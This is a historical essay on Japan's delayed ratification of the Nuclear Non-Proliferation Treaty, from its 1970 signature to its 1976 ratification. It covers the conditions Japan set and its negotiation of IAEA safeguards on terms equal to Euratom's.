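# Japan's delayed ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970–1976, and the conditions it set

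## What did the treaty ask of Japan?

Most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Japan signed it on 3 February 1970 but did not ratify it until 8 June 1976.

Japan's delay is puzzling because it is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack, and its government had already renounced nuclear weapons as a matter of policy. Masako Toki, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributes the delay largely to opposition to a treaty that treats states unequally. Toki also mentions concerns about energy and a limited domestic debate about whether Japan might one day want nuclear weapons. Other governments also hesitated. Italy signed in January 1969 but did not ratify until May 1975,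 whereas Ireland signed and ratified on the same day in 1968, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, an article on Canadian and American policy after India's 1974 nuclear test, lists Japan, Italy and South Korea among the notable holdouts.

### The bargain, article by article

Much of the eleven-article *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), depends on whether a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Article IX defines this as a state that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China meet that definition. Japan could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it would remain one unless the parties amended the treaty, which every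 nuclear-weapon state in the treaty would have to approve.

Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", and not to seek help in making them. This also rules out nuclear explosives for civil engineering, though Article V promises such states the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost. Article II does not mention enriching uranium or separating plutonium, the two technologies that yield the material for a bomb. It also does not forbid a state to rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, provided that the state has no control over them.

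Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning accounting, measurement and inspection that would detect the diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Exporters may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to such a state only if the nuclear material involved comes under safeguards. The inspections must avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. Paragraph 4 lets states negotiate their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". That option suited Western Europe, which already had a common inspectorate, but Japan had no such regional partners.

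In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This was the treaty's main material benefit for Japan, which was about to build dozens of reactors. But the article guarantees neither a quantity of fuel nor a price, and it leaves open whether a supplier may attach its own conditions.

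The nuclear-weapon states' obligations are looser still. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Article VIII provides for a conference after five years to review how the treaty is working. Japanese diplomats had pressed for that clause, according to an internal Foreign Ministry paper from January 1975, *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Wilson Center Digital Archive).

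Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council. The same Foreign Ministry officials cited this article to critics who wanted to keep the option of nuclear arms, arguing that Japan could leave if it could ever be secure only with such weapons. Otherwise, the commitment would last at least until 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, when the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods.

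### Signature, ratification and deposit

A state joins a treaty like the NPT in steps. By signing, it accepts the text and commits itself not to undermine the treaty's purpose, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. The treaty binds the state fully only after ratification, which normally requires its parliament's approval. The government then deposits a formal document, the instrument of ratification, with a depositary, which keeps the treaty. The NPT has three depositaries, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) records that Japan deposited its instrument in Moscow, London and Washington on the same day.

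Under Article III, a state that ratified late also had to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it deposited its ratification, and the agreement had to enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. A government that ratified before negotiating would therefore be bargaining over inspections against a deadline, with its main concession already made. Counted from Japan's deposit on 8 June 1976, the eighteen months ended on 8 December 1977. Japan's agreement entered into force on 2 December 1977, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center, the Japanese foundation that supports the government's inspections.

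### The fuel cycle and Japan's suppliers

Nuclear fuel passes through a series of industrial steps, and around 1970 Japan depended on foreigners for most of them.

In its long-term plan for nuclear power, *原子力の研究、開発及び利用に関する長期計画*, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (1972) put known domestic uranium reserves at about 8,000 short tons of uranium oxide. It expected Japanese reactors to need that much every year by 1980. Power companies had to buy abroad, and had contracts for about 65,000 short tons, roughly two-thirds of what they would need until 1985. Canada was an early source. ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia, dates a long-term purchase agreement with Canadian suppliers to September 1967.

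Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors need a higher share, and raising it is called enrichment. Uranium that is enriched far enough can be used in a bomb. Japan depended almost entirely on the United States for enriched uranium. The commission described the United States as the only country in the "free world" that sold it commercially. The American agreement with Japan covered 328 tonnes of uranium-235, enough for 26 reactors on which construction was due to start by 1973. The planners expected American capacity to reach its limit around 1980, and hoped to enrich some uranium in Japan during the following decade.

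Japan's choice of reactor had created this dependence. Its first commercial power reactor came from Britain and ran on natural uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *What is Japan's atomic ambition?*, every later one was a light-water reactor, which needs enriched fuel. The first three of these entered service in 1970. Both the light-water technology and the fuel came from the United States.

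Reactor fuel is spent after a few years, but it still contains usable uranium, as well as plutonium formed while the reactor ran. Reprocessing dissolves the spent fuel and separates the two chemically. The plutonium can then be used in reactor fuel or in a weapon. Japanese planners wanted it for fuel. Japan had little uranium of its own, so in the 1950s it had chosen to develop the fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes (Nautilus Institute, 2015). The commission calculated that, until breeders were ready, recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would cut the need for natural and enriched uranium by about 15 per cent each. It expected Japanese reactors to have produced about 45 tonnes of plutonium by 1985.

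In the early 1970s Japan could not yet reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale. British Nuclear Fuels took some of Japan's spent fuel under contract, as ATOMICA (2005) reports in its entry on the British–Japanese nuclear agreement. A public corporation was building Japan's first reprocessing plant to a French company's design at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo. Construction began in June 1971, according to JAEA's *東海再処理施設の沿革*, a short history of the plant. The planners expected the plant to open in fiscal year 1974 with a capacity of 210 tonnes a year, but it did not handle spent fuel until September 1977, after a dispute with Washington.

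Suppliers also kept some control over the nuclear fuel they sold. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told the House of Commons that suppliers usually forbade buyers to send fuel to another country without their permission, though none had yet refused a transfer to Britain (Hansard, 1976). The United States supplied the fresh fuel for most of Japan's reactors, so it kept a say over what happened to that fuel years later.

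### Who inspects whom

Under safeguards, the operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays on the site, and the government sends reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the records, count and identify fuel items, attach seals and cameras, measure material with instruments and take samples for laboratory analysis. If the records and the measurements disagree, the difference has to be explained.

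The IAEA had already been applying safeguards in Japan since 1959, at first to natural uranium from Canada, as JAEA notes. Supplier countries wanted proof that Japan was not diverting their exports to military use, and Japan accepted IAEA inspection to provide it. Foreign Ministry officials wrote in the paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive that, by 1975, almost all Japanese nuclear material was under IAEA safeguards through bilateral agreements with these suppliers. Ratification would extend inspection to the small remainder, so Japan cared more about the terms of inspection than about the principle of being inspected.

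Those terms looked more favorable for Western Europe. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded by France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, had its own inspectors, who checked nuclear material across the member states. A West German plant might well receive a French or Italian inspector, so this was not self-inspection. But the inspectors answered to an institution that the member governments had set up and could influence. If the IAEA agreed to verify Euratom's findings instead of repeating its work, a West German factory would receive fewer outside inspectors than a Japanese one.

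The difference mattered commercially because inspectors see how a plant works, and Japanese companies hoped to compete with European and American ones. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission warned in 1972 that if inspections leaked trade secrets, they would discourage research and damage the national interest. It thought a reliable national system of accounting and control would leave IAEA inspectors with less to do, because under the new safeguards for NPT members the agency would verify each state's own system. Japan could try to build a national equivalent of the system the Europeans shared, and parity with Euratom was the central demand in the statement Japan issued when it signed the treaty.

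### The alliance, the principles and the Diet

The NPT offered Japan no defence against a nuclear attack. Japan relied for that on the US–Japan Security Treaty of 1960, under which the United States undertakes to act if anyone attacks territory under Japanese administration. The Security Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. The nuclear umbrella, the understanding that the United States would use them to defend Japan if necessary, rests on statements by American leaders and on their credibility. Under Japan's 1976 defence outline, which Toki quotes, the country was to "rely on the U.S. nuclear deterrent" against nuclear threats. From 1970 either government could end the Security Treaty with one year's notice, whereas the NPT was to run for at least 25 years. A Japanese politician could reasonably ask what would protect the country if the alliance ended while Japan was still bound by its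 promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X allowed withdrawal from the NPT on three months' notice, but this was only a partial answer because building a deterrent takes much longer.

Japan had already renounced nuclear weapons as a matter of policy. The Three Non-Nuclear Principles commit it not to manufacture nuclear weapons, possess them or permit their introduction into the country. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato set them out in 1967, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, adopted them by resolution in 1971, according to Wikipedia's *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*; Toki gives 1968 for the adoption. They never became law, so a later government could have dropped them without breaking any promise to another state. Ratifying the NPT would make the first two an international obligation, subject to inspection.

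Ratification needed the approval of both houses of the Diet, the House of Representatives and the House of Councillors. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed throughout the period, but it had strong internal factions, and the cabinet had to win over the party's own members before it could count on a vote. In April 1975 Foreign Minister Kiichi Miyazawa met leading party officials to discuss ratification, a meeting summarised in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *NPT Issue* (1975).

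### Chronology, 1968–1977

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February 1968 | Japan and the United States sign a new nuclear cooperation agreement |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 3 February 1970 | Japan signs the NPT |
| 5 March 1970 | The NPT enters into force |
| 1971 | The IAEA completes its model safeguards agreement for NPT members |
| April 1973 | Euratom and its non-nuclear-weapon members sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
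| November 1973 | Japan and the IAEA agree in principle on treatment equal to Euratom's |
| May 1974 | India tests a nuclear device |
| 24 May 1976 | President Gerald Ford welcomes the Diet's approval of ratification |
| 8 June 1976 | Japan deposits its instrument of ratification |
| September 1977 | Japan and the United States agree on the operation of the Tokai reprocessing plant |
| 2 December 1977 | Japan's safeguards agreement with the IAEA enters into force |

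## Why did Japan sign in 1970 without ratifying?

Japan signed the NPT on 3 February 1970, thirty days before the treaty took effect on 5 March. Signing helped the government dispel suspicions that it wanted nuclear weapons. It also let Japan commit to the treaty in two steps, signing first and ratifying later, which would not be possible once the treaty was in force. The government held back ratification mainly because it wanted inspections no more burdensome than Western Europe's, and in early 1970 nobody had yet negotiated the agreements that would set those terms. Opposition to the treaty, including within the LDP, was another reason to wait.

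### Japan's objections to the draft

On 10 May 1968, seven weeks before the treaty opened for signature, Japan's ambassador to the United Nations, Senjin Tsuruoka, explained his government's objections to a General Assembly committee. Australia's mission in New York cabled excerpts to the Department of External Affairs (1968) in Canberra. Tsuruoka endorsed the spirit of the treaty but saw no "equitable balance" between states with and without nuclear weapons in the draft's treatment of security, disarmament and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

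On security, Tsuruoka pointed out that countries like Japan would give up nuclear weapons for at least 25 years while the nuclear-weapon states went on making them. Some of those states, and other countries able to build a bomb, might never join the treaty. He therefore wanted the nuclear-weapon states to accept an obligation to protect the countries that renounced the weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had drafted a Security Council resolution on the subject, which he considered politically significant but not enough to remove those countries' fears.

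The demands about civil nuclear energy were more specific. Tsuruoka wanted simple, largely mechanised safeguards, with "identical standards" for every non-nuclear-weapon state, including those that already had a regional system (a reference to Euratom). He argued that once all of a country's nuclear material was under safeguards, suppliers should trade with it more freely, and that no country should have worse access to fuel because it had renounced the bomb.

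Japan also cared about the definition of a nuclear explosive. Tsuruoka accepted that nobody could yet distinguish a peaceful device from a weapon, but expected the ban on peaceful devices to lapse if science ever made the distinction possible. Until then, Japan would read "nuclear explosive" narrowly, as a device designed to release a large amount of nuclear energy within microseconds, accompanied by shock waves. On that reading, the treaty left Japan free to build fusion reactors and the experimental assemblies used to develop fast reactors.

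Despite these objections to its terms, Japan still supported the treaty. Japan was among the 95 states that voted for it in the General Assembly that June, with 4 against and 21 abstaining, according to the IAEA's record of the vote.

### What Japan obtained in the text

Japanese diplomats had been lobbying Washington since December 1966, and later Moscow. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an internal paper dated 16 October 1969, compares their requests with the finished text. The ministry's disarmament office concluded that the treaty had met every request except equal safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states. The Soviet Union had refused these, although the United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to accept inspection of their civil activities voluntarily.

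That score overstates what Japan gained. Japan had asked for a promise to make "every effort" to reach a disarmament treaty that would cover stored nuclear weapons, but Article VI commits parties only to negotiate in good faith. Japan had also opposed giving the nuclear-weapon states special privileges in amending the treaty. Those states kept a veto, though members of the IAEA's board, including Japan, had one too. Japan failed to win an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosives. Other countries had pressed for several of the same changes, so it is hard to tell how much Japan's requests mattered.

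Japan first asked for regular reviews of the treaty in December 1966. When a later draft provided for only one review conference, after five years, Japan asked both superpowers in September 1967 for further conferences at five-year intervals if a majority of parties wanted them. The final text includes this provision. Sweden and others made similar requests, although the ministry later credited the conference simply to Japan's insistence. The conference gave Japan a place to raise demands it had not managed to get into the treaty.

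Japan also wanted the treaty not to interfere with its alliance with the United States. In another paper, the Foreign Ministry's disarmament office thought that if the treaty banned an ally's "introduction" of nuclear weapons into a country, it would weaken the Security Treaty and harm Japan's security. The office considered such a ban unlikely, because the United States was thought to keep tactical nuclear weapons in West Germany and the Soviet Union had not made an issue of introduction in the earlier talks. Japan's non-nuclear principles rule out introduction, but only as a matter of policy.

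### Papers on a Japanese bomb

While the diplomats negotiated, other officials and scholars were writing about whether Japan should keep the option of building nuclear weapons. None of these papers was a cabinet decision, so it matters who wrote them and for whom.

The Foreign Ministry's Foreign Policy Planning Committee, an internal forum of officials, discussed nuclear questions in July 1965, February 1966 and April 1969. A report on the period, which the ministry published in November 2010, indicates that members of the government had thoroughly debated nuclear armament before Japan signed the treaty, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010).

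Japan's foreign ministry was responding to a television programme about a meeting between Japanese and West German diplomats in the resort of Hakone on 4 and 5 February 1969. In the West German account, the head of the Japanese delegation said that Japan could build nuclear weapons if a threat arose on the Korean peninsula, and that the two countries should cooperate to free themselves from the United States. Egon Bahr, then head of policy planning at the West German foreign ministry, remembered the Japanese making similar remarks. The Japanese ministry could not confirm the remarks from its own files, but did not rule out that its officials had made some of them. Even if they did, remarks made between diplomats do not show that Prime Minister Sato's cabinet wanted a bomb.

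In a ministry paper of 25 September 1969 on the principles of Japan's foreign policy, senior officials called more directly for Japan to keep the financial and technical potential to make nuclear weapons, without making any, whatever pressure other countries applied. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed* summarises a report in the Japanese daily Mainichi Shimbun on the 100-page, top-secret text, which was drafted as an internal guideline. Such a guideline does not commit a cabinet, although the Monitor called this one a secret decision by Japan. Keeping such a potential was also compatible with the NPT, which does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing.

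Other papers came from the Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency directly under the cabinet. *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi, 2018) identifies at least 17 reports on nuclear matters that the office commissioned or collected between 1963 and 1970. Minro Shigaki, the official in charge, told Kishi that the office chose its topics and authors without input from the prime minister's staff.

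In December 1964, six weeks after China's first nuclear test, the political scientist Kei Wakaizumi wrote one of these reports. He advised against a Japanese arsenal, but wanted Japan to stay ahead of China in science and industry in case nuclear weapons ever became unavoidable. In March 1967 two other advisers, Teiji Yabe and Kiichi Saeki, briefed Sato in person. The report they seem to have given him recommended a cooperative attitude to the NPT and warned that an independent arsenal might look like distrust of American protection and undermine the alliance. American intelligence soon knew of a similar paper. *Japanese Expert Considers Nuclear Defense* (Evans, 1967) describes it as a draft that Saeki and others had prepared for Sato to use in Diet debates on the treaty.

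The best-known study appeared in two volumes, in September 1968 and January 1970. Its authors were the nuclear chemist Hidetake Kakihana, the political scientists Yonosuke Nagai and Michio Royama, and Hisashi Maeda, a journalist who knew disarmament well. The first volume, mainly Kakihana's work, covers technology and cost. The group thought that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but that a meaningful nuclear force was another matter:

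- **Material:** The reactors at Tokai could produce about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, but it was under IAEA safeguards and Japan had no plant to separate it.
- **Time:** A bomb would take about six years and at least four tests. A missile guidance system would probably take at least eight years.
- **Cost:** A modest force would cost an average of 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years, and a small but high-performance one 201.6 billion.

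Royama was the main author of the second volume, on strategy and diplomacy. About half of Japan's population lived in the Tokaido belt, the chain of cities running west from Tokyo, so the country could not tolerate even one hydrogen bomb there. Unlike France, which had built its own arsenal against a single nuclear threat, Japan faced both China and the Soviet Union. A Japanese bomb would alarm China and make both superpowers suspicious. The group concluded that nuclear weapons would not make Japan safer and would probably leave it in a more difficult position.

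After the newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed the study in 1994, many people took it for secret government research on nuclear armament. Kishi considers this very misleading. The cover carried no secrecy stamp, Royama published the second volume as a chapter of a book in March 1970, and the office printed a version in its monthly journal that May. Kishi thinks the office wanted to build public support for a non-nuclear policy. If so, the study is better evidence of how the government hoped to defend its policy than of how it chose that policy.

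Most of these writers opposed building a Japanese bomb for the foreseeable future, and some wanted Japan to remain able to build one. The government could sign the NPT without choosing between those positions.

### Why February 1970?

At the Kremlin on 4 September 1969, Soviet Premier Aleksei Kosygin urged Japanese Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi to follow the Soviet example and ratify the treaty. Aichi answered that Japan could arm itself with nuclear weapons but that its people were firmly resolved not to, according to The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in '69* (2007).

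Many people in Japan wanted to wait. According to JAEA's handbook on non-proliferation, they thought that the treaty did too little to oblige the nuclear powers to disarm or to protect other states, treated states unequally in the peaceful use of nuclear energy and lasted too long. China and France had not joined either. The government gave two reasons for signing anyway. Nearly a hundred states had already signed, so if Japan still held out, others might suspect it of wanting nuclear weapons. The government also expected to press its demands more effectively if it signed before the treaty took effect.

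Signing in February 1970, before the treaty took effect, also let Japan join in two steps. Under Article IX, a state that had signed by then could ratify later, with no deadline, while a state that had not could join only by accession, which would bind it immediately. If Japan had waited another five weeks, it would have had to choose between staying outside and accepting all the obligations at once. The government did not give this as a reason for signing, but it is the clearest practical difference the February date made.

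### The statement of 3 February 1970

Japan issued a statement when it signed, and JAEA reproduces it in full. The government began by supporting the spirit of the treaty and asking France and China to join. It accepted that the treaty discriminated between two classes of states, but insisted that the nuclear powers must eventually end this by abolishing their nuclear weapons. It then listed eleven points that it would keep in mind when ratifying the treaty and at later review conferences.

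| Point | Japan's position |
|---|---|
| I.1 | The nuclear-weapon states need to take concrete steps towards disarmament under Article VI. |
| I.2 | They must not use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, against states that have none. |
| I.3 | Japan values the American, British and Soviet declaration on helping victims of nuclear aggression, and hopes for further measures. |
| I.4 | Until it ratifies, Japan will watch the disarmament talks and the implementation of the Security Council's resolution, and will study other matters of national interest. |
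| I.5 | Japan takes note of the right to withdraw. |
| II.1 | Japan's safeguards agreement must not put it at a substantial disadvantage compared with other parties. The government will begin ratification only after taking full account of this. |
| II.2 | Japan welcomes the American and British offers to accept safeguards, and wants other nuclear-weapon states to follow. |
| II.3 | Safeguards must be simple and cost-effective, use national systems as far as possible and protect industrial secrets. |
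| II.4 | Non-nuclear-weapon states should not bear an unfair share of the cost. |
| II.5 | The new safeguards should replace those in Japan's agreements with the United States, Britain and Canada. |
| II.6 | Nobody may restrict a peaceful activity, or refuse supplies for it, because it could also serve to make weapons. |

Foreign Ministry officials later condensed the list into three concerns: disarmament, the security of non-nuclear states and equality in peaceful uses. Only the third contained a condition that an outsider could test. Under point II.1, one could compare Japan's safeguards agreement with Euratom's on the number of inspections, inspectors' access and their use of local findings, although the word "substantial" left some room for judgement. This condition also made a delay almost inevitable, because Japan had no terms to compare with its own in 1970. The IAEA did not finish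 its model agreement until 1971, and Euratom did not sign its agreement until April 1973. Japan later negotiated terms that it accepted as equal.

The conditions on disarmament and security were much looser. In Point I.4, Japan promised to watch events until it ratified, but did not specify how many weapons the superpowers had to give up or what guarantee would be enough. The government could therefore declare these conditions met whenever it wanted. In the January 1975 paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, officials counted the American–Soviet arms-control agreements of 1971–1974 as progress on disarmament. On security, they cited the easing of tension between the nuclear powers and Japan's new relations with China. Yet when Japan ratified in June 1976, it was still urging the nuclear-weapon states to take concrete disarmament steps and do more to protect other states, so it would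 probably have gone on waiting if it had applied these two conditions strictly.

Loose conditions were also useful in domestic politics. Officially, the government was waiting for the nuclear powers to make disarmament efforts, but 1973 documents described in The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) suggest that it really wanted to avoid upsetting LDP hawks who favoured nuclear weapons. The demand for disarmament may still have been sincere, since Japan had made it consistently from 1966, but the lack of disarmament cannot by itself explain the delay.

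Point II.6 was too broad to work as a test, but it may have mattered more to Japan than either of these. It would protect reprocessing and enrichment, which Japan wanted for its energy supply. It would also protect the potential that the September 1969 paper recommended keeping. Toki repeats a claim that Japan refused to sign until the United States promised not to interfere with its plans for reprocessing. The statement mentions no such promise, and point II.6 reads like a demand that had not yet been met.

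### What Japan gained by waiting

Like Japan, West Germany attached its views to its signature. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) records that the West German ambassador handed the American secretary of state a note and a statement at the signing. West Germany did not ratify until 2 May 1975. Such statements do not change a treaty or bind its other parties, but they matter because the signatory can still withhold ratification.

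Signing without ratifying helped Japan most in its talks with the IAEA. The agency and the treaty's sponsors wanted a country with such a large nuclear industry to join, and Japan had announced its condition publicly, which made it harder for its diplomats to settle for less. With the IAEA's consent, Japan also held "preliminary" negotiations to find out what terms it would get before the treaty's eighteen-month time limit began.

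Waiting also postponed a fight in the Diet. Opposition parties attacked Sato's cabinet for ignoring the advice not to sign early. Sato answered on 17 February 1970 that although Japan had signed, the government would ask the Diet to deliberate fully on ratification. A month later Aichi told a committee of the House of Councillors that Article VI and the five-yearly reviews showed how far the treaty reflected Japan's views. The government could thus present the signature as a commitment when dealing with other countries, while still treating the final decision as open at home. The United States did not always want quick ratification either. President Richard Nixon later advised Sato in private to take his time.

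Some Japanese wanted to take this strategy further and stay outside the treaty to press the nuclear powers to disarm. By January 1975, Foreign Ministry officials had rejected this. They argued that nuclear armament was so unrealistic for Japan that the freedom to pursue it was almost worthless as a bargaining chip, and that growing distrust of Japan would weaken its calls for disarmament. I think their argument is strong against delaying ratification to obtain disarmament, but weaker against delaying it to obtain equal inspections, which the IAEA could grant.

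Even so, the delay put Japan at a disadvantage. It had spent years asking for a review conference, but when the first one met in 1975, Japan could attend and make proposals but not vote, because it had signed the treaty without ratifying it.

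## Did Japan get the same inspections as Western Europe?

On paper, Japan got nearly the same terms as Western Europe. The IAEA promised to treat it no less favourably than Euratom, provided that Japan's own inspection system became as independent and technically effective as Euratom's. But when Japan ratified the NPT in June 1976, its inspection agreement with the IAEA was only an agreed draft. Japan signed it in March 1977, and the details that determined how many inspectors would visit each plant came after that.

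### From the nuclear powers to Euratom

The Japan Times reports from declassified diplomatic papers that Japan first argued, in 1969, that inspections should put it on an equal footing with the United States and the other nuclear powers. The IAEA held that only states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection. The United States strongly resisted any change to this, and Japan asked to be treated like Euratom instead.

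Ambassador Tsuruoka had already made that request in May 1968, when he called for identical standards for every non-nuclear-weapon state, including those with a regional system. Japan therefore dropped the larger of its two demands and kept the one that required no concessions from the nuclear powers.

Japanese companies were still worried about inspections after the government signed the treaty. In April 1970 the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, planned to send a mission abroad to study the new safeguards. It feared that inspections would put Japanese firms at an international disadvantage throughout the treaty's 25 years.

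These companies already knew what inspection involved. Japan's nuclear agreements of the 1950s let supplier countries inspect their exports themselves. The suppliers later handed this work to the IAEA, beginning with the United States in 1963, according to JAEA.

### The 1971 model agreement

The NPT left the details of inspection to each member's agreement with the IAEA, and in April 1970 the agency's board set up a committee to draft a standard text. About 50 countries took part in some 80 meetings over ten months, according to JAEA's *包括的保障措置協定(INFCIRC/153 型保障措置協定)*. The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

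Older agreements covered only specified plants or materials, and their terms varied because each country negotiated its own from a rough set of principles. The model agreement covers all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, and every country starts from the same text. This already gave Japan much of the equality it wanted.

The model's main method is material accountancy, a kind of bookkeeping. The operator and the inspectors divide a plant into areas and measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. From time to time the operator also measures everything inside. The inspectors then calculate:

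material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480, its books should show 120 kilograms. If the operator can find only 118, then two kilograms are unaccounted for. This does not prove that anyone diverted plutonium, because measurements are imprecise and material can stick inside equipment. The IAEA must therefore report both the missing amount and the margin of error. Seals and cameras supplement the accounts.

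The model also restricts where inspectors can go. On a routine visit, they may examine the records but enter only "strategic points", places agreed in advance where they can make the key measurements or use seals and cameras. To go elsewhere, they need a special inspection, which requires consulting the government. Inspectors can therefore check a factory's uranium without touring its production line.

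Another rule limits the amount of routine inspection. The unit is the man-day, one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours. JAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives the annual maximum for each type of plant:

| Type of plant | Maximum man-days a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Plant handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is higher |
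| Other plants, such as factories making ordinary reactor fuel | 100 + 0.4 × E |

E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Enriched uranium counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A factory that handles 400 tonnes of 3 per cent enriched uranium a year has an E of 360 and a maximum of 244 man-days of inspection. A reprocessing plant that separates 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year has a maximum of about 949, equivalent to three inspectors working there all year.

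These are ceilings, and the IAEA sets the actual inspection effort below them based on the form of the material, the country's fuel cycle and the effectiveness of its national system. It normally gives a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at plants handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, but it may make some visits unannounced.

The remaining protections concern industrial secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must keep it confidential. A government can object to a particular inspector. It can also keep sensitive designs on its own premises, where the IAEA must go to examine them. Japan's agreement also lets the country request a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can measure what crosses the boundary instead of studying the process inside.

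In its January 1975 paper, the Foreign Ministry claimed that the model fully reflected Japan's position, and JAEA's account of the committee's sessions supports part of that claim. In late 1970 the IAEA's staff proposed detailed rules that borrowed heavily from the old system and left out national systems, although the committee had already agreed to use them. Japan, West Germany, Britain and Canada jointly persuaded the committee to drop the borrowed rules, define the purpose of safeguards more clearly and add requirements for national systems. Japan also secured its own amendment, which required an operator to make a special report on an accident only if nuclear material had been lost.

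The committee also limited the inspection effort, restricted routine access and dropped a proposal to let the IAEA station inspectors permanently in a country. All three changes suited Japan, but JAEA does not credit Japan with them. Other industrial countries had the same interests, so Japan might well have obtained much of the model without bargaining for it.

### The "preliminary" talks

Western Europe negotiated first. Like Japan, the Euratom countries that had signed the NPT had said they would ratify it only after reaching a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Fischer, writing as an IAEA official, reports in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* that talks began in November 1971 and produced a text in July 1972, after seven rounds. The agreement would bring more than half the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons under NPT safeguards.

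The two sides signed the agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973). The Japanese Foreign Ministry's 1975 paper gives the date as April 1973 in one place and April 1974 in another. The second date is evidently a mistake.

Japan's own talks with the IAEA began in 1972. Both sides called them "preliminary" to avoid triggering the eighteen-month time limit in Article III.4. If formal talks had begun in mid-1972, Japan might have had to bring an agreement into force by the end of 1973. The limit arguably did not apply to a country that had signed but not ratified the treaty, but calling the talks preliminary removed any doubt.

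In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same methods and to the same extent as the Euratom countries. In return, Japan had to organise its own system of accounting and control and create the same technical conditions for domestic inspections as Euratom had. This was demanding, because Euratom had been inspecting plants for more than a decade.

The Nuclear Material Control Center had already opened, with the government's approval, on 15 April 1972 in anticipation of Japan's joining the treaty. But more than a year after the November understanding, the Foreign Ministry was still preparing to resume the talks, according to its January 1975 paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

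The ministry insisted that the new round would also be preliminary. Its officials added that even a satisfactory result would not settle whether to ratify, because the government would also have to weigh disarmament, security and other national interests. This left the cabinet free to wait for its own party, some of whose members had doubts about the national system.

In 1975, the two sides settled the draft of the safeguards agreement that met Japan's condition, but they had not yet signed it. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, dates the agreement to that year.

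### What Japan had when it ratified

When Japan ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976, the IAEA had promised it equal treatment and the promise was written into a draft agreement, but the agreement had not been signed. Yasue Katori signed for Japan and Director General Sigvard Eklund for the IAEA in Vienna nine months later, on 4 March 1977. The agreement entered into force on 2 December 1977, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978).

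The Euratom agreement was not yet in force either when Japan ratified the treaty. It took effect on 21 February 1977, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark*. Japan could compare its draft with the text of Euratom's agreement but could not yet see how the IAEA would apply it.

These dates also suggest that the eighteen-month deadline was less strict than Japanese officials had feared. West Germany ratified the NPT on 2 May 1975, so its agreement should have taken effect by early November 1976, but it did so more than three months late. Japan met its deadline with six days to spare.

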